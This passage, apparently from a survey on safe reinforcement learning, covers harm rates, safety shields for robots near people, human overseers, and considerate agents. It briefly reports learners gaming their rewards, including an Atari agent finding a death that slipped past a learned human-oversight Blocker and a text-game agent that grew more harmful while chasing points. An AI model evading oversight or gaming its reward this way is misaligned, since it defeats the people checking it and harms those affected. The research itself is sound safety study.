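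Outside a simulator, nobody can replay a moment to see what a different action would have done. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) addresses this problem in medicine. It defines the harm rate of an action a, relative to a reference action a′, as the probability that a person does worse under a than they would have under a′. In its opening example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

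Real data contain only one of the two outcomes for each patient. Researchers can estimate the average and spread of each treatment's results, but they have to assume a value for ρ, the correlation between a patient's result under one treatment and the same patient's result under the other. If results follow a bell curve, the harm rate is Φ((m′ − m)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m and m′ are the average outcomes under a and a′, and σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′, with s and s′ the standard deviations. Suppose a is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is 36 percent if ρ is 0 and 13 percent if ρ is 0.9, and collecting more ordinary data cannot show which is right. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a range of values for ρ.

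Their method subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from each outcome and then learns as usual. They show that, with the matching β, this is equivalent to limiting total harm, so choosing between a penalty and a constraint matters less here than choosing the reference action. On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a policy that ignored harm scored 6.06 with a harm rate of 27 percent. The harm-aware policies scored between 4.90 and 5.70, with harm rates between 6.5 and 13 percent, depending on β and ρ. The policies learned from a fixed set of records without exploring, so these harm rates describe finished policies.

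## Blocking unsafe actions around people and robots

A budget limits harm only on average, and the learner usually has to cause some harm before the penalty rises. A shield acts earlier, checking every action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors and replacing any that could lead to harm. In principle, it can protect people starting in the first minute of training, when the policy's actions are still almost random. How well it protects them depends mostly on how it predicts what they will do next.

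### The shield as a loop

Suppose the delivery robot's policy proposes speeding up past a woman who is looking into a shop window. The shield then goes through four steps:

1. It computes the path the robot would follow if it carried out the action for a fraction of a second and then braked to a halt.
2. It computes everywhere the woman could be during that time, which researchers call her reachable set.
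3. It checks whether the path and the set overlap at any moment before the robot has stopped.
4. If they don't overlap, the robot carries out that fraction of a second of the action. If they do, the robot brakes along the path that passed the previous check.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, gave a learning robot arm a shield of this kind. Their proof that it works relies on the robot always having a tested braking plan. A robot at rest can safely stay at rest, and it takes a new step only after finding a safe way to stop from the end of that step. "Safe" here means that the robot will have stopped before anyone touches it, though a person can still walk into it.

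Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It needs 0.6 seconds and about 0.5 metres to stop. If the woman could move at up to 2 metres per second, she could cover 1.2 metres in that time, so the robot may keep its speed only while she is at least 1.7 metres away. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second, it needs a gap of only about 0.6 metres, so it can pass closer to her. Self-driving cars can follow a similar distance rule.

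### Barrier functions

A control barrier function does a similar job with a formula. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For the delivery robot, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input, such as the robot's speed. Then h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has some available u for which

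∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant times h. The closer the robot gets to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach, and it may not cross the edge. A robot that starts in the safe region and always satisfies the condition stays there. If the policy outputs an input that breaks the condition, the shield substitutes the closest input that satisfies it.

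Suppose α(h) = h, with distances in metres and times in seconds. If a man is standing 2.5 metres ahead, h is 2 and the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre it may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, and at half a metre it must stop. But if he is walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, at 1 metre the robot has to back away at 0.9 metres per second or faster. If it can't reverse that fast, or has a wall behind it, no available input satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds.

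The safe region can include contact. *ContactRL* (2025) uses a barrier function as a shield between a learned policy and a robot arm that touches people as part of its work. The shield changes the commanded motion only as much as needed to keep the arm's kinetic energy, ½mv², below a limit.

### How far a person could move

Thumm and Althoff assume only that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from an industrial safety standard. After half a second, someone who started at a known point could be anywhere in a circle 2 metres across. After three seconds, the circle is 12 metres across, wide enough to span most streets. Worst-case prediction requires no assumptions about what the person wants, but because the circle grows so quickly, it is practical only over short periods. It therefore suits robots that brake quickly and shields that check often.

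A learned model of walking gives a much smaller region, because most people keep walking in roughly the same direction. SoNIC, the crowd-navigation robot with a budget for intrusions, used predictions of this kind. But a region that contains the person 99 percent of the time misses one in every 100 people the robot passes. Few of those misses would end in a collision, but collisions can't be ruled out.

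Exploration makes learned predictions less reliable because the data come from people near a robot that was behaving in familiar ways. An unfamiliar manoeuvre may make someone jump sideways. A worst-case region still contains that person, provided they don't jump faster than the assumed limit. It makes sense to use worst-case regions for the half-second in which the robot must be able to stop, and learned predictions for choosing a route, where a mistake usually causes a delay rather than an injury.

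### Robot arms beside people

Robot arms provide the best evidence on shields, partly because they can stop quickly and stay at their workbench. Thumm and Althoff simulated a six-joint arm whose policy chose a new target position five times a second, while the shield checked the motion 250 times a second. The simulated person replayed one motion-capture recording of somebody walking up to the bench and turning a wrench, with random shifts in position and starting time. The arm trained for 6,000 episodes with the shield and another 6,000 without it.

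When the arm had to reach random positions, the unshielded arm hit the person in about 20 percent of episodes, or some 1,200 times. The shielded arm never hit the person while moving, although in about 10 percent of episodes the person walked into it after it had stopped. Both ended with a success rate of about 65 percent, and the unshielded arm learned slightly faster.

The result changed when the person stood in the arm's direct path. The arm without a shield collided in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that, and it never learned to reach the goal. Each collision ended the episode, so the arm rarely got to practise the rest of the movement. A large penalty for collisions did not solve this problem. The shielded arm learned to go round the person. Shielding can therefore help learning as well as safety, although some of this benefit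 comes from the rule that a collision ends the episode.

Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023), in *Human-Robot Gym*, extended this approach to eight simulated tasks, each with a built-in shield and between 8 and 15 recordings of human movement. In the six tasks they tested, learners solved reaching and picking up objects, and had some success at lifting an object together with a person and at handing one over. They failed at taking an object from a person and at building a stack together. The researchers attributed the failures to difficult handling and complex human movement. All the learners trained behind the shield, so the results can't show how much it limited their performance.

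In a separate test on the lifting task, learners did only slightly worse with two recordings they had not trained on. This suggests that they can handle some variety in human movement, but it doesn't show much about how they would handle a person's reactions, because a recorded person can't flinch. When a recorded person has to wait for the robot, the software moves the recording slightly back and forth until the robot has done its part.

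A shield that often brakes the robot is unpleasant to work beside. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, counted these interventions while an arm learned to reach targets near a person replayed from a recording. The shield overrode up to 7.5 percent of the policy's decisions early in training and about 2.5 percent later. The researchers then added an earlier check of each whole action. If an action was likely to trigger the brakes, the software replaced it with one that passed the check, chosen either at random or for being close to the original. Both versions reduced interventions to about 0.25 percent. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and choosing a close action reduced it slightly.

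They also ran the trained policies on a real arm in a space shared with a person. The policies were trained in simulation, so nobody was near a real arm while it was exploring, and the test demonstrates only the transfer of a finished policy with its shield.

In the Safety Gym simulator, the same shield prevented every collision with moving machines called "gremlins", both during and after training. However, it had the exact position of every obstacle, while the policy had only simulated range sensors. The researchers gave the shield this information because range sensors can miss an object hidden behind another. Allowing for hidden objects would have made the shield more restrictive, but a shield on a real pavement has to allow for them.

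### Contact gentle enough to allow

A robot arm that must stop before anyone can touch it can't hand over a screwdriver. Human-Robot Gym addressed this by slowing the arm to 5 millimetres per second before contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows much faster contact when the person's body is free to move out of the way.

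The danger depends on whether the arm can trap someone. If a tool with an edge strikes a hand, the study's energy limit is 0.375 joules when the hand can move freely and 0.02 joules when the arm could clamp it against a table. In one test, the arm had an effective moving mass of 4.26 kilograms, so these limits correspond to speeds of about 42 and 10 centimetres per second. The limit for a blunt blow to the face is 0.11 joules in both cases, or about 23 centimetres per second at the same mass.

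The shield checks whether clamping is possible before it chooses a limit. The arm can clamp a hand against a table only if the hand can reach the table, the gap between arm and table is no wider than the hand, and some part of the arm is moving towards the table. If any of these conditions is false, the shield uses the higher limit. It makes a similar check for hands caught between two parts of the arm.

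To measure how much time this saves, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at the bench, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the arm stood still. They then calculated how far the arm would have got along a preset path beside those people. An arm that halted whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base would have completed 7 percent of what an unshielded arm would have done. One that stopped at the last safe moment would have completed 59 percent, and one with the new shield 93 percent. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a person working beside a moving arm, the arm that stopped at the last safe moment completed 56 percent and the one with the new shield 94 percent.

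The contact tests used instruments in place of people. The arm pressed against a force sensor set to the stiffness of different body parts, and struck pendulums of different weights. Every measurement stayed within the limits. These experiments are strong evidence about the shield, but only indirect evidence about learning with the shield in place, because none of them included a learning agent.

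These tests also suggest a weakness in using a single energy limit to cap contact force, as *ContactRL* does. Thumm and colleagues use a formula from the industrial standard in which an impact with energy T on a body part of stiffness K produces a peak force of √(2KT), so the same energy produces twice the force on a part that is four times as stiff. Either the limit has to suit the most vulnerable part that the arm might hit, or the shield has to locate each part. An energy limit also covers only the initial impact, so a separate system has to detect whether the arm keeps pressing and, if it does, release the person.

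### Learning among pedestrians

In *SELFI* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a wheeled robot learned in three areas of one building: a café and entrance area, an office entrance, and a set of narrow corridors. It drove laps for up to two hours in each area while people went about their business. For protection, it relied on a pretrained controller, penalties for bad behaviour, and human operators who could take over remotely, rather than a shield in the strict sense.

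The method computes the value of a planned path as Q = J + Q̄, where J is the existing controller's score for the path and Q̄ is a correction learned from experience. Q̄ starts close to zero, so the robot at first behaves like the existing controller and departs from it gradually. The learner lost 0.3 points for a bumpy floor or a collision, which a bumper detected, and 0.1 for coming within half a metre of somebody, measured from the edge of the robot and its safety margin.

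The operators had to intervene less and less, and by the fifteenth lap almost never. With the competing methods, interventions increased over the first few laps before declining, and the robot still needed a few at the end. Testing only the finished policies would not reveal the extra interventions needed during learning.

The researchers did test the finished policies, for five laps in each area. These are the averages per lap:

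| Method | Collisions with people | Interventions | Seconds too close to someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that does not learn | 1.33 | 0.73 | 21.5 |
| Learned correction to each action (Residual RL) | 3.20 | 2.07 | 28.7 |
| Existing controller, tuned further (SACSoN) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 18.0 |
| SELFI | 0.20 | 0.27 | 8.0 |

SELFI was clearly the best of the four, but at 0.20 collisions per lap, it hit about three people in 15 laps. The participants followed set paths and had been told to slow down or stop if the robot got in their way. Passers-by without such instructions might be hit more often.

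The two hours also exclude 50 hours of driving data that the researchers collected in the café area while choosing the method's settings. People in the café were therefore around the robot for much longer than the headline figure suggests. When the researchers gave the learner the 50 hours of data in advance, it needed only one intervention at the start and none after five laps, which is a good argument for reusing old data. The university's committee for research on humans decided that the study was not human-subjects research under federal rules.

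In *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025) built a navigation robot that keeps improving from its own trips in the place where it works. A robot like this never reaches a final policy, so a method that is safe only after training would not protect the people around it.

Other recent work tries to reduce how much the robot has to learn by driving. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) improved a navigation model through trial and error in a simulator, where its success rate rose from 27 to 39 percent and its collision cost fell from 2.01 to 1.41. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the software generates 16 candidate paths from the robot's current camera view, scores them, and learns from the scores without driving any of the paths. However, the scores come from a map of a single moment, so a woman walking across the robot's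 path appears only where she is at that moment.

### People as the shield

Before shields like these were common, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried using human overseers in *Trial without Error* (2017). Two of the researchers watched software learn to play Atari games, which were slowed down to give them time to react. For the first 4.5 hours, they blocked every move they considered catastrophic, replaced it with a safe one and penalized the learner. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate their decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

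The rule in Pong was to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and the rule in Space Invaders was not to shoot one's own barriers. The learner never broke either rule. Road Runner was harder because the character could die in many different ways on the first level. The scheme cut deaths in that game from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but did not eliminate them.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker worked well for 16 million frames and then failed. Dying at the right moment let the character repeat the easy first level and collect more points, so training reinforced any death that the Blocker missed. The agent eventually found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. A mistake in a shield can therefore be much more dangerous when the agent is still learning than when its policy is fixed, because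 a learning agent will repeat an unsafe action that the shield misses if the action earns more reward.

The researchers estimated the labour as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. Once the learner had mostly stopped trying the forbidden move, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such a learner would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, they estimated at least a year.

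The overseer therefore has to spend more time teaching the Blocker when the policy is careful. On a pavement, serious mistakes are rarer than in Pong and take many more forms, and nobody can slow events down for the overseer.

Later researchers have tried to reduce this labour. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) added a learned model of the environment so that the system would need less oversight. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which works with real robots, gives most of the overseer's job to a second software agent. That agent decides when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control, and it learns alongside the robot's policy. A person still has to stand by to take over, which is sensible because the second agent will also make mistakes while it learns.

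### Wrong assumptions about the person

A speed limit of 2 metres per second covers a brisk walk but not a jog. In the earlier example, the delivery robot kept its full speed until the woman was 1.7 metres away. If she jogs towards it at 3 metres per second from that distance, the robot will still be moving at about half a metre per second when they meet. SoNIC's finished policy had a similar weakness and collided more often among rushing walkers.

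The designer can raise the assumed speed, which makes the robot slower around everyone. Sensor limits are harder to fix. Thumm and Althoff assume that the system can measure every joint of the person within a known error, for example with motion-capture cameras. Pavements don't have such cameras, and a shield can't protect someone it hasn't detected unless it treats every hidden space as possibly occupied.

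The low-energy shield also relies on people not actively moving into painful contact. If the arm moves at 0.4 metres per second and somebody swings a hand towards it at 1.6, they approach each other at five times the arm's speed, and the impact has 25 times the energy it would have if the hand were still. The shield's contact limits are also the same for everyone, with no separate values for children or frail people, and are based on the assumption that human skin resembles the skin of animal dew claws. These approximations may be acceptable for adults in a factory, but they are a poor basis for allowing a robot to make contact with strangers.

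### Robots that freeze

Researchers use the term "freezing robot problem" for a robot in a crowd that can't find any movement it classifies as safe. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and people who might move at 2 metres per second, the delivery robot needs a gap of at least 20 centimetres to move. With a gap of 30 centimetres, it can creep along at about 13 centimetres per second. In a packed street, it would stand still until the crowd left.

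Robot arms have a milder version of the problem. The shielded arm ran out of time in about a quarter of the random-goal episodes, and Thumm and Althoff found that a person was blocking the way in most of the failures. The low-energy shield is one way to address this, since an arm that is allowed to touch people doesn't have to stop for every person in its way.

Another response is to predict that people will make room, as pedestrians do for one another. This would get the robot moving, but it makes safety depend on their cooperation and could teach the robot to push in, which is why SoNIC trained among walkers who never made way. The operator loses time if the robot waits, and pedestrians lose time if they have to make way for it.

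### Stopped but still in the way

Most of these shields are designed on the assumption that a stopped robot is safe. This is reasonable for an arm bolted to a bench, but wrong for a delivery robot halfway across a road and incomplete for one that has stopped in front of a wheelchair. The Safety Gym tests include a small example of the same problem. When a target changes, a button that the robot was allowed to touch can become forbidden, so standing still does not keep the robot safe. The researchers therefore left the buttons out of the shield.

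Designers can define a different safe state, such as having cleared the crossing or reached a wide stretch of pavement. They must then show that the robot can always get there, which is harder than showing that it can brake.

A shield that prevents collisions can still let a robot frighten people, for example by racing towards someone and stopping 10 centimetres from her shins. Hirose and colleagues came closer to measuring fear by asking twelve people to rate the robots on nine questions. SELFI scored better overall than the methods they compared it with, and the difference was statistically significant on four questions. In the encounters they illustrated, people got stuck in front of or behind the competing robot, while the SELFI robot moved aside early. SELFI's penalty for coming too close probably helped, so penalties like those discussed earlier can address some of the problems that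 a shield does not.

### Policies that depend on the shield

A policy that trains behind a shield may never learn to be careful. If it steers towards a pedestrian, the shield brakes before anyone gets hurt, and the robot loses only a little time. The same policy could be dangerous if the shield failed or somebody removed it to make the robot faster.

The Pong experiment shows that this can happen even when the learner pays a penalty for every blocked move. After mastering the game, the learner still attempted the forbidden move in about 1.2 percent of episodes. When Saunders and colleagues switched off learning and made the policy always choose its preferred move, the rate fell to zero. Changing the policy this way without switching off learning did not help. Their explanation is that, as learning continues, the network gradually forgets a danger it rarely meets.

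Larger penalties don't reliably stop a robot from depending on the shield. When Thumm and colleagues penalized a Safety Gym robot 0.01 points for each intervention, it relied on the shield as much as before. At 0.1 points, it avoided the shield above all else and did its task badly. Setting a limit on interventions didn't produce a good policy for the arm either. Their earlier check on each action worked better, but it adds another layer of protection around the policy without making the policy itself safer.

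The simplest solution is to leave the shield on permanently, as Saunders and colleagues did with the Blocker. This protects people during and after training, as long as the sensors, brakes and assumptions about people remain good enough. Before removing the shield, an operator should test the policy without it in simulation, where unsafe actions can't injure anyone.

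## Rewarding the learner for its effect on others

Budgets and shields limit what a learner may do to other people. Another approach adds a term to the learner's reward that is higher when others can do well after the learner has finished. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Be Considerate* to build what they call a considerate agent. They adopted the point from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that a side effect is worth preventing only if it harms somebody's interests.

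### A payment at the end of the episode

The considerate agent collects its ordinary reward r₁ throughout an episode, which could be one delivery round. When it reaches a terminal state s′, it also receives an auxiliary reward for the condition in which it leaves the world. Its reward for that last step is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where γ is the discount factor and F(s′) estimates how well others can do from s′ onwards. The weights α₁ and α₂ are the "caring coefficients". With α₁ at 1 and α₂ at 0, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. With α₁ at 0, it ignores its own reward entirely.

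The learner may not know who will come next or what they will want, so it works with a set of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. Each V can stand for a different person or for a different guess about the same person. Alamdari and colleagues define F in three ways:

- Expected value: F = Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average over all the possibilities.
- Worst case: F is the lowest V(s′) among the value functions with any probability at all.
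- Penalty only: F = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the learner started. Making someone worse off lowers the reward, but making them better off than they were at the start adds nothing.

Suppose the delivery robot ends its round in a loading bay that a caretaker uses afterwards. The bay as the robot finds it is worth 10 to him. Both coefficients are 1, and there is no discounting. The robot can end its round in three ways:

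| Ending | Robot's own reward | Value to the caretaker | Total, expected value | Total, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave crates in the doorway | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| B: stack the crates by the wall | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| C: stack them and clear some old pallets too | 4 | 14 | 18 | 14 |

The robot picks C under the expected-value form, because the caretaker gains 4 points for every point the robot gives up. Under the penalty-only form it picks B, since it would lose a point by clearing the pallets and gain nothing.

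The worst-case form agrees with the expected-value form here because there is only one caretaker and the robot knows his values. Now suppose two caretakers are equally likely to come next, and the cleared pallets end up against one caretaker's locker. Ending C is worth 24 to one and 4 to the other. The average is still 14, so the expected-value form still picks C. The worst-case form scores C at 4 + 4 = 8 and B at 15, so it picks B.

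The choice also depends on the caring coefficient. With α₂ at 0.3, the expected-value totals are 8.6, 8.0 and 8.2, so the robot blocks the doorway. Like any fixed penalty, a caring coefficient stops protecting people when the robot's own reward for a harmful action is large enough. Even with α₂ at 1, the robot will block the doorway if that earns it 17 points instead of 8.

The penalty-only form does not guarantee that the agent will do no harm. In the first version of the work, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) noted that an agent could do some damage and then do enough good to cancel it out. For example, the robot could break the caretaker's lamp and then unlock a gate that saves him the same amount. If a single V adds together the values of several people, one person's gain can offset another's loss.

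### Four tasks in a shared kitchen

Alamdari and colleagues tested the expected-value form in a simulated kitchen, where one agent prepares food and leaves, and then another comes in to do the same. Each agent loses one point for every action it takes. They compared a learner with no auxiliary reward, one that considered only its own possible future tasks, and the considerate agent, which considered the next agent's. Each cell of the table lists the first agent's extra steps and then the next agent's, compared with what each would have needed if it had started from the original kitchen and acted without considering any other agent.

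| Whose future the learner considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0, can't finish | 0, can't finish | 0, can't finish | 0, 0 |
| Its own | 1, 0 | 1, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the ordinary learner leaves the fridge open and the remaining food spoils. Both of the other learners close the door, which takes one step.

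In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. The learner that accounts for its own future cleans up in one step, which would be enough for its own needs. But the next agent has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps.

In Salt, the ordinary learner doesn't return the salt shaker. The learner that plans for itself puts the shaker back on the top shelf because the learner is tall, so the shorter agent that follows needs an extra step to get it down. In Cookies, the first agent has no use for the oven but turns it on unprompted before leaving, which saves the next agent two steps.

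The considerate agent took five extra steps in total over the four tasks, which let the next agent finish three tasks that would otherwise have been impossible and finish the fourth sooner. The kitchen tasks make this look easier than it is, because the learner knew exactly what the next agent would want and could do.

### Protecting one's own future tasks

The middle row of the table is a simplified version of a method from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), which was meant to spare designers from listing everything a robot should leave alone. The method assumes that after the agent finishes its present task, it will receive another at random, which is to reach some goal state i. If the agent could reach i in N steps, that future task has a value of γ^N. The auxiliary reward is the average of these values over possible goals, multiplied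 by a weight β. Breaking a vase makes every goal that includes an intact vase unreachable, so the agent loses reward for breaking it even if the designer never listed vases.

The future-task reward solves one problem with rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state. In one grid world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and it can't restore the starting state whichever way it pushes. An agent rewarded for reversibility had no further reward to lose, and it pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. The future-task agent pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved.

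But the method can make the agent interfere with others. In another grid world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Once he has eaten it, no future task involving that dish is possible, so the agent took a detour to remove the sushi from the belt. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for being able to do a future task only to the extent that it could also have done the task if it had followed the baseline from the start. Interference fell from once per episode to zero in the exact version of the method and from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode in a neural-network approximation.

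The diner gets to eat because the belt brings him the dish by default. The agent's reward does not account for his hunger, so the agent would not bring him the dish if the belt jammed.

The considerate agent's penalty-only form could have a similar problem when other people act while the learner is still working, because it compares the final state with the starting state. Suppose a courier is about to take the loading bay's last trolley, which would lower the caretaker's value from 10 to 6 even if the robot did nothing. If the robot gives no weight to the courier, it can gain up to 4 points by hiding the trolley. Alamdari and colleagues leave comparisons with states other than the starting state to future work.

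### Setting the caring coefficient

In a larger grid world based on the game Minecraft, Alamdari and colleagues studied two agents that each had to build a box in a factory with a single key. With α₂ at zero, the first agent left with the key and the second could build nothing. With a small positive α₂, the first agent returned the key on its way out, losing little or no reward. With a large α₂, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent. This reduced the first agent's reward by more than it increased the second's, so their average reward fell.

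The 2021 version includes a variant in which both agents work at the same time and the learner's reward at every step includes the other agent's reward, weighted by α₂. Returning the key lowered the learner's own score by 1 point and raised the other agent's by 90, so the learner started returning it once α₂ passed 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ exceeded 1, the learner also let the other agent use the key first. This lowered the learner's own score from −25 to −33 and raised the other agent's from −33 to −25, leaving the total unchanged.

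Much larger coefficients may be necessary when only one person needs the help. In a grid world with a mail room, five other agents might later need a key that the learner has used. With α₂ at 1, the learner left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. With α₂ at 5, it took the key to a room that four could enter. With α₂ at 25, it took the key to the common area, the only place the fifth agent could enter. When the reward averages over everyone, the learner loses little reward by ignoring the person with the fewest options, such as a wheelchair user on a pavement full of walkers.

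A learner can also give different agents different weights. In one test, a learner crossed a plot where a second agent kept a garden and lost 20 points whenever anyone walked through it. The learner took the short cut through the garden when it gave the gardener no weight, and went around when the weight was 1. When the weight was 10, it spent 50 points on a fence to keep everyone out, which forced a third agent, whose weight was only 1, to take the long way too.

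### What the learner has to know

The kitchen results depend on strong assumptions. The other agents follow fixed policies, so they don't learn to exploit a helpful robot or avoid a rude one. In the main version, they act only after the learner has finished. The learner also has a reasonably accurate distribution over their value functions, which Alamdari and colleagues obtained in several experiments by training the other agents first. The researchers suggest that a household robot working while the residents are out comes close to the two-stage setting. A delivery robot among pedestrians doesn't fit that setting, because the pedestrians act at the same time as the robot.

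Giving the auxiliary reward only at the end creates another difficulty. If the learner has left things worse for others, F may be very negative, and the learner can avoid it by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't be optimal if every step carries a penalty, there is no discounting and some policy is certain to finish, because the step penalties would add up without limit. With discounting, their total is limited, and a large enough final penalty could make it worthwhile never to finish.

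### The harm done before the policy is considerate

The auxiliary reward changes which policy is best but doesn't restrain the learner while it searches for that policy. An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out what an ending is worth by reaching it, so the considerate agent may have to walk off with the key before it learns that doing so is a bad choice.

Alamdari and colleagues trained the factory agent for 700,000 steps at each value of α₂. It acted at random 20 percent of the time, making about 140,000 random moves per value, and they report scores only from after training. The random moves harmed no one because the second agent was software whose value function they had already computed. In a real workshop, a person would have had to wait for the key while the learner practised.

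Suppose the robot in the loading bay explores at the same rate, choosing one of the three endings at random in 20 percent of its rounds. It will then block the doorway in one round out of 15, even after it has learned that this is the worst option. Over 300 rounds, the caretaker finds his door blocked 20 times. A higher caring coefficient won't help him, because the random choices don't depend on the reward.

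Krakovna and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, which they call "a learning problem", from avoiding side effects, which they call "a reward design problem". They say that methods for either problem only partly solve the other. Their agents began by acting entirely at random and gradually stopped exploring, and the results cover only the last 1,000 of at least 50,000 episodes.

The considerate reward can still reduce harm during training, because the learner's deliberate choices improve as it learns. It could reduce harm further if the learner had a good model of the world, because the learner could then predict the final state and calculate F before acting. But the protection would then depend on the model, which a designer could also use in a shield.

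### Swapping places

Where could a learner get an idea of what others want? Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, proposed that it use its own experience, following the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. Their agent learns ordinary Q values for itself. It then constructs an imaginary state in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and asks its own Q function how good that state would be. A second function, which chooses the actions, learns from the target

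β · (own value) + (1 − β) · (value after swapping places)

where β is the agent's selfishness. At 1 the agent is an ordinary learner, and at 0 it cares only about what it takes to be the other's reward.

In the first test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other, and a harmed cat left the room. The robot earned a point for every step it remained in working order. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually managed to survive without harming it.

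In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human could both collect from a set of nine batteries. Each earned 1 point for their first battery, 0.9 for their second, 0.8 for their third and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4 points, while a split of five and four yields 7.4 in total. The robot's and human's rewards were most equal when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

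Empathy of this kind fails when the other agent is unlike the learner. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that likes being plugged into a wall socket, but a cat would not. Conversely, if a delivery robot has a padded shell and has never suffered from a bump, it could conclude from its own experience that bumping into people is harmless.

With this method, the learner must also experience harm itself before it can predict harm to others. The cat robot's exploration rate fell from 100 percent to 1 percent over the first million steps, so it started out moving at random, with no useful values to project onto the cat. It also received the swapped view even when the cat was out of sight, which would be impossible for a real robot.

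### What other people believe

A robot can cause trouble without damaging any object, by making someone's beliefs false. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines such side effects as changes to what others know or believe that the learner's objective did not specify. They include false beliefs, ignorance, and true beliefs that lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a virtual assistant correctly tells a man that the shopping mall is open during a pandemic, so he goes there and gets infected.

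An extension of the considerate agent covers some of these cases. The original method uses V(s), the value of a state s to the next person. But someone who can't see inside a cupboard acts on what they have seen before, so the extension uses V(h, s), where h is the history of what that person has observed. The value still depends on s because the state determines what will happen to them.

Klassen and colleagues tested this in another simulated kitchen. The robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks, and can put them back in either. A woman who comes in later expects to find everything where it was. The robot doesn't know which she will want. The table gives her extra penalty after following each kind of robot:

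| Situation | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes she sees everything | Robot that allows for her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| She wants the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| She wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns her of a wet floor | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The ordinary robot put everything in the nearest cupboard. The second robot chose the cupboard closest to the other agent, which would have helped her if she had known about it. The third put everything back where it belonged and lost 4 points by doing so. It also walked round the warning sign instead of knocking it over, and closed the cupboard so that she wouldn't find and eat the expired food.

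The researchers wrote the woman's possible policies by hand, and the robot had no explicit model of her beliefs. It avoided misleading her only when a false belief would lower her expected reward, so it had no incentive to be honest when she would do equally well while deceived.

Exploration can also make beliefs false, such as a driver's belief that the robot will stop at the kerb, and the method doesn't prevent that. Klassen and colleagues say that their account covers only the effects of a fully trained policy.

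### Harm in text games

Grid worlds contain very few ways to treat someone badly. In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels record whether a choice involves deception, theft, killing or other wrongs, and whether it reduces other characters' well-being. This reduction is called disutility, and an agent's disutility score is the number of scenes in which it causes one.

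*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of the games, setting the harm done by random play at 100. Training an agent only to score points made it considerably more harmful than random exploration. It earned 29.7 points, against 12.0 for random play, but its disutility was 177 and it killed 62 percent more often.

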